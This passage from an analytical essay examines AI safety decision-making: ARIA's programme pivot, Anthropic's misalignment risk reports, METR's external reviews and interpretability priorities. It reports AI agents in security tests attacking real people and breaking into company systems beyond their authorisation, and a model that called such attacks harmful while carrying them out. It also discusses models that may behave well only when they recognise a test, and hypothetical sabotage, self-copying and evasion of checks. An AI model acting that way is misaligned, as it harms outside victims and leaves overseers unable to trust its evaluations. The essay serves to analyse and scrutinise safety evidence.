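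In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second area. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the £18 million for adapting AI models, about 30% of the budget, went to the verification tools instead. ARIA also made cybersecurity the first priority and dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as grids, although existing projects could finish. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

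The programme's stated purpose changed too. In early 2025 ARIA was promising to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". According to Ammann's version, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, for example by protecting critical software from attack.

ARIA's main explanation is that AI improved faster than the agency had expected. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had predicted. He now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the skills the cancelled team would have worked on. He had told colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop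 it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

The evidence he cited came partly from METR's tests, so a leading advocate of proof helped to redirect £18 million based on test results. He was right to use them, because no one could have proved how capable the next models would be.

ARIA had another reason to move away from physical applications. It had wanted to show that using AI behind a gatekeeper is far less risky than giving people direct access to a general chatbot. This would reduce the overall danger only if developers kept the riskiest models away from the public. According to ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that they might do so. If anyone can get a dangerous model without a gatekeeper, it makes sense to protect the systems that people might attack with it.

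These reasons fit the timing of the changes, but they are the agency's own account. Trouble finding a suitable team could also have contributed, since the 2024 thesis had listed as an open question whether Britain would attract strong enough participants for the second area. ARIA doesn't mention Dickson or Hatfield-Dodds, but by starting with software, the programme put off the physical modelling that both had thought unrealistic. Hatfield-Dodds had also said that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda".

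Professional outlook is a better explanation of what ARIA kept. ARIA redirected the cancelled money to proof tools rather than to better tests of AI models, and it says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged. Funders with a different background might have reacted differently to the same news. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole AI security field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance.

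Outlook may also have influenced the choice of cybersecurity. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive after the cancellation, had led HACMS, an American defence programme that put verified software, including seL4, into vehicles such as a helicopter. The software withstood teams of attackers who tried to break in. But Ammann had already named cybersecurity in early 2025 as a promising use, and Dalrymple gave the practical reason that results come faster in information technology.

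Outside events therefore seem to explain why and when ARIA changed its plan, while the leaders' outlook helps to explain why they stayed with proof. This is only one programme with a small group of decision-makers, and nobody can test whether a director from machine learning would have chosen differently.

The new plan also includes testing. In 2024 Dalrymple criticised red-teaming, in which skilled people try to make a system misbehave, because it gives little assurance about anything they didn't try. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects had two tracks, one for teams that build and verify critical components and the other for adversarial evaluation.

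## Decision records of frontier AI laboratories

The companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide whether those models are safe enough to use, and some now publish their reasons. Anthropic's records are unusually detailed. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". They wrote the report as practice, in case the company's safety policy came to require such reports. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman described the report as the first document from a frontier laboratory that could reasonably pass for a safety case about losing control of an AI.

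Full risk reports followed in February and August 2026. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and did not plan to release its strongest model, Model 2, which it used only internally. It was not slowing development broadly.

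### Eight claims

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is about a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, for example, or plant flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or copy itself to outside computers. In simplified form, the company estimates the danger from each kind of misalignment by multiplying three things:

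P(the misalignment exists) × harm it would do if nobody stopped it × P(nobody stops it)

It then argues that in each case at least one of the three is small. "Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones. "Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to get round the checks on it without anyone noticing. With those terms, the eight claims come to this:

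| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Misalignment that the company already knows about has low expected harm |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| 4 | Unknown, severe but context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm |
| 5 | People would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 |
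| 6 | People are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3 |
| 7 | The list of dangers is good enough |
| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately builds in misalignment is low |

Claim 3 matters most for the worst case. Anthropic doesn't argue that a severely and pervasively misaligned model would do little harm, and claim 6 offers only moderate hope of stopping it, so nearly all the reassurance has to come from the first factor, the chance that such a model exists.

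### The evidence for "very unlikely"

Four lines of evidence support claim 3, and Anthropic grades each one separately. None of them earns "very unlikely" by itself.

Anthropic begins by arguing that severe, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" in its new models because it never found the problem in earlier models trained in similar ways. Downer's argument about airliners is the same, that a new airliner should do about as well as the old ones if not much has changed. Anthropic acknowledges the argument's weak point in the section's limitations, where it says that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

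The next evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The results were obvious enough that ordinary checks would probably have caught them, and Anthropic doubts that normal training would produce anything so extreme. As in mutation testing, people plant only the faults they can think of. A model that accidentally learned to deceive might do it less obviously than one trained to deceive. Anthropic grades this evidence "somewhat unlikely", and it became less confident in it after a recent hacking incident.

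The third argument concerns the training processes that produced these particular models, and Anthropic gives it the same cautious grade. The last argument rests on the alignment assessment, a large set of tests and investigations of the finished model. Anthropic thinks the assessment had many chances to expose a misaligned model and is reasonably robust to evaluation awareness, so it again uses the word "unlikely".

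How do two verdicts of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" add up to "very unlikely"? They can, if the evidence is at least partly independent. Suppose experience with earlier models leaves a 10% chance that the new one is severely misaligned, and suppose the assessment would catch such a model 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean assessment the chance is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

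But both pieces of evidence rely on claim 1. If models can hide what they are doing, then a clean history and a clean assessment are what Anthropic would see either way. Say there is a 10% chance that claim 1 is wrong, and that in that case the probability of severe misalignment is 30%, because none of the evidence counts. The total becomes

0.9 × 2.2% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 5%

Three of those five percentage points come from the case where claim 1 fails, and no improvement in the assessment can remove them. These numbers are only illustrative. Littlewood and Rushby's two safety channels had the same weakness, because one misunderstanding could affect both.

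Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took up the same issue after Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, reasoning that an assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood calls this assumption the "reliability of the assessment". It adds that current assessments aren't critical, because a model at that level seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If that is right, the case for the model's safety rests mostly on this prior belief and rather little on the tests.

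### How close this comes to a safety case

The August document has the main parts that Lee and colleagues look for in a safety case. It makes claims that can be true or false, gives evidence for them and explains how the evidence supports them. It also partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers argue only from tests of a finished model, since the third argument under claim 3 is about how the company made the model.

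Anthropic departs from the tradition in how it states its target. Aviation's target is a number, so an engineer can at least calculate how far the evidence falls short of it. "Very unlikely" is much harder for a critic to test. If severe misalignment did turn up in one model, Anthropic could say, without contradicting itself, that an unlikely thing had happened.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticises companies for not making structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could confirm or refute. This is slightly unfair to a document with eight numbered claims, one of which has four numbered sub-claims, but it is right that outsiders could not refute them. Cotra, who works for METR but was writing independently, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores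 on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

A verification engineer would look for the specification gap in Claim 7, since Anthropic's estimate holds only for the dangers on its list. The company's case for the list is essentially that it thought hard and found these possibilities. Safety engineers have more systematic ways to search for dangers, such as Leveson's STPA, but these methods can't prove a list complete either.

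Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and published the result. An AI reviewer can find weak arguments, but it is less useful for judging whether the system is safe, because a faulty checker might pass itself. The ACL2 prover's check of its own code had the same limitation.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August document a moderately positive surprise. He had been sceptical of such reports, but was won over by how much the company voluntarily disclosed, some of it alarming. Such disclosure is the main benefit of a safety case to people outside the company, because if they reject the conclusion, they can see which step they disagree with.

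### What a model answers and what it does

The incidents behind the new rating test claim 2, which is about misalignment the company already knows about. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The testers had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the full extent of what the models could do. The model was Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI reported no resulting harm.

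AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October, reports what happened when the institute ran the scenario again. In some runs, researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

Asking this model about right and wrong would have reassured an assessor about the very behavior that was bad. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a milder gap of the same kind in people when they compared software researchers' advice with the articles in their field. In both cases, answers are poor evidence of conduct, so an assessment has to put the model in a situation where it can act.

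Even then the result can be hard to interpret. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and remarked more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or they may just be better at recognising tests. If a model would attack in 10% of real cases, but always behaves when it recognises a test and mistakes one test in five for the real thing, testers would see attacks in only 2% of runs. An older model with the same underlying rate that never recognises a test would attack in 10% of runs, so the newer one would look five times safer without being any safer. The replays of Mythos 5 are some evidence against the second explanation, at least for that model. If being told that the target was real made no difference, its behaviour may not have depended much on whether it thought it was in a test, though it may also not have believed what it was told.

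Anthropic also had incidents that summer, but in these the boundary between test and real use failed in the opposite direction. Claude models in cybersecurity tests were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they got into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases. AI agents first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that this search had missed transcripts from a set of runs that also had internet access, and found a fourth case among them, from January.

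The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first search. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude read those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the first search, which missed the fourth incident because it was outside the transcripts anyone had thought to search. Reading those 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

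Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents and had judged their expected harm to be low, but they then led to real break-ins. The break-ins explain the change of rating, though they don't refute claim 2, which concerns catastrophes, because none occurred. They also make the timing of the August report awkward, because Anthropic published it before reviewing the transcripts of the British incident. When it assessed them in October, it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

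### METR's reviews

Anthropic lets METR review parts of its risk reports, and the terms of each review affect how much a reader can conclude from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, describes itself as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

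METR can reject Anthropic's argument and still think the risk is low for its own reasons, such as what it knows about the limits of current models. Readers can easily mistake that agreement on the conclusion for approval of the argument.

In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) examined the argument that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had arrived since, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version. The same thing had happened in March, when METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions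 of a report on sabotage. In both cases, outside review led the company to change its written argument but not its conclusion.

The reviews of 5 November were based on far more access. For 11 weeks, a small METR team looked at computing records, staff surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models. It also held roughly 15 interviews with employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because the company's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at about double the earlier rate of progress.

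METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and allowed for the true figure plausibly being above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

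The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores up to October gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other laboratories lowered the estimate to 1.4. These measurements are too imprecise to show which side of the threshold a company is on. The decision therefore depends on who has to prove what, as it did in the launch decision that Vaughan studied. A figure of 1.97 counts as below the threshold if Anthropic is presumed to be below until somebody shows that it has crossed, but if the purpose is early warning, "plausibly above" ought to be enough.

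*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra, who concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The filing doesn't credit METR, and the timing might be a coincidence.

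### Evidence that readers can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

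Friedman called his belief in a Lean-checked theorem an appeal to authority. Believing METR's finding is much more purely an appeal to authority, because nobody outside the two organisations can rerun METR's analysis, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the proof checker. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to combine it. Most of the METR team settled on a factor of two, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

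Some evaluations published under METR's name depend even more on the company. In September METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of another model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR discloses all of this at the top of the page. An engineer from a carmaker would find this familiar, since carmakers also approve parts largely on the supplier's account of the data.

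### Thresholds judged by asking people

For its February report, Anthropic surveyed employees about how they used the model and treated their answers as evidence that the model couldn't yet automate research. METR thought the survey provided very little information about the level of risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results, apparently by mistake. In a small survey, one answer can make a nearly unanimous result appear unanimous.

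METR's deeper objection was that people are bad at answering this kind of question. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. In the autumn assessment, staff who voted with emoji in informal polls on the company's chat system reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's actual rate of progress was about twice the old rate. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day and a half still waits as long for the training run, and most of the experiments may lead nowhere. A threshold based on how much faster employees felt they worked would have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of six, and in February the error could have been in the other direction.

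METR's own headline figure is also partly a poll. "About twice as fast" is what most of the team thought after weighing conflicting evidence, and METR acknowledges that its estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the recent speed-up is subjective. The evaluators had better data than the employees and more practice in judging it, but their conclusions still depended partly on the opinions of a few people.

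The decision relied on staff opinion because adequate benchmarks were lacking, not because anyone preferred opinion to measurement. Kinniment and colleagues had warned that the abilities that matter most for AI research were becoming harder to measure, and when no useful benchmarks remain, staff are the people who have seen the model work. An evaluation team with a strong verification background would have faced the same shortage, but it might have noticed the miscounted answer sooner.

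### Full explanation or useful evidence

Tests and surveys treat a model as a black box. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the model is computing from the numbers inside it. A complete account of that computation would be the closest a learned system could come to verification, because an engineer could check the mechanism without relying on a sample of its behaviour. For years, much of the field hoped to produce such an account eventually.

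On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team gave lower priority to seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that the team will concentrate on safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text were making progress and were already in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main protection.

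Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, had identified a drawback of this choice earlier. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes his view that such methods are a promising way to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a tool detects 30% of misaligned models and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound ones. An alarm would raise the probability of misalignment from 10% to 77%, but finding nothing would lower it only to about 7%.

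The partial tools can therefore provide good grounds for stopping a release, but little support for going ahead with one. A full explanation could in principle do both, so giving up on one matters to anybody who wants a positive argument for safety. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more capable than people, but he thinks that helping with earlier systems would be reason enough to invest.

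This decision is more informative than most about the role of engineers' training. The researchers who moved away from complete explanation had spent years pursuing it, and presumably still value it. Their education was the same in December as before, but they had changed their estimate of what they could finish in time.

### Why these arguments were enough

Published records show which arguments a company accepted, but seldom who found them convincing, who objected, or what those people had studied. The 2025 pilot report is a partial exception, since it names its authors and came with two reviews, an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and one by METR. Bowman had been a professor working on language and machine learning, and another author, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded a charity evaluator, yet both signed the same conclusion. Agreement among four people on a document they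 wrote together is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the theory that training determines which arguments people find convincing.

Three other explanations would account for records much like these, whatever their authors had studied. The strongest is that none of the eight claims could be proved, because nobody has a formal definition of misalignment. A lifelong verification engineer who joined the team in July would also have had to write about earlier models, deliberate experiments and assessments, or refuse to write anything. This explains why the argument is empirical, but not why parts of the empirical work were weak, since a larger survey and a wider first search were both possible.

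Lack of time explains some of that. Anthropic says its first search for incidents relied on AI agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The misalignment review was lightweight, and METR had ten working days for its tests of Mythos 5.1. People who are short of time use the evidence they can get, as Thiokol's engineers did when they had one evening to make their case to NASA about the O-rings.

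Critics prefer competition as the explanation, and Anthropic partly agrees. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, publicly objected that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. He also objected to a second, weaker framework that doesn't bind the company on models it uses only internally, as Model 2 was at the time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended both changes as necessary flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for regulation. He also argued that Anthropic is far more effective at raising standards industry-wide if it stays at the frontier.

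That last argument gives the company a constant incentive to find its evidence sufficient. Competition clearly explains the redactions, because Anthropic says so, but its effect on the risk ratings is harder to see. Anthropic gave up the "very low" rating in August, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support it. A company that wanted only to look safe would have kept that rating. According to Cotra, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training after the summer's incidents to improve safety. Competition may have had less effect on how either company interpreted a given result than on how much time anyone had to collect more evidence.

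To separate the effect of engineers' training from other influences, a researcher would need records of disagreement inside a company that identify who held each view. The most useful would come from the review that Anthropic carries out before it starts using a new model internally. If former verification researchers voted to wait more often than colleagues who read the same file on the same day, deadlines, competition and the missing specification could not explain the difference, because both groups faced them. Anthropic has published a description of that review process, but not how individual reviewers voted.
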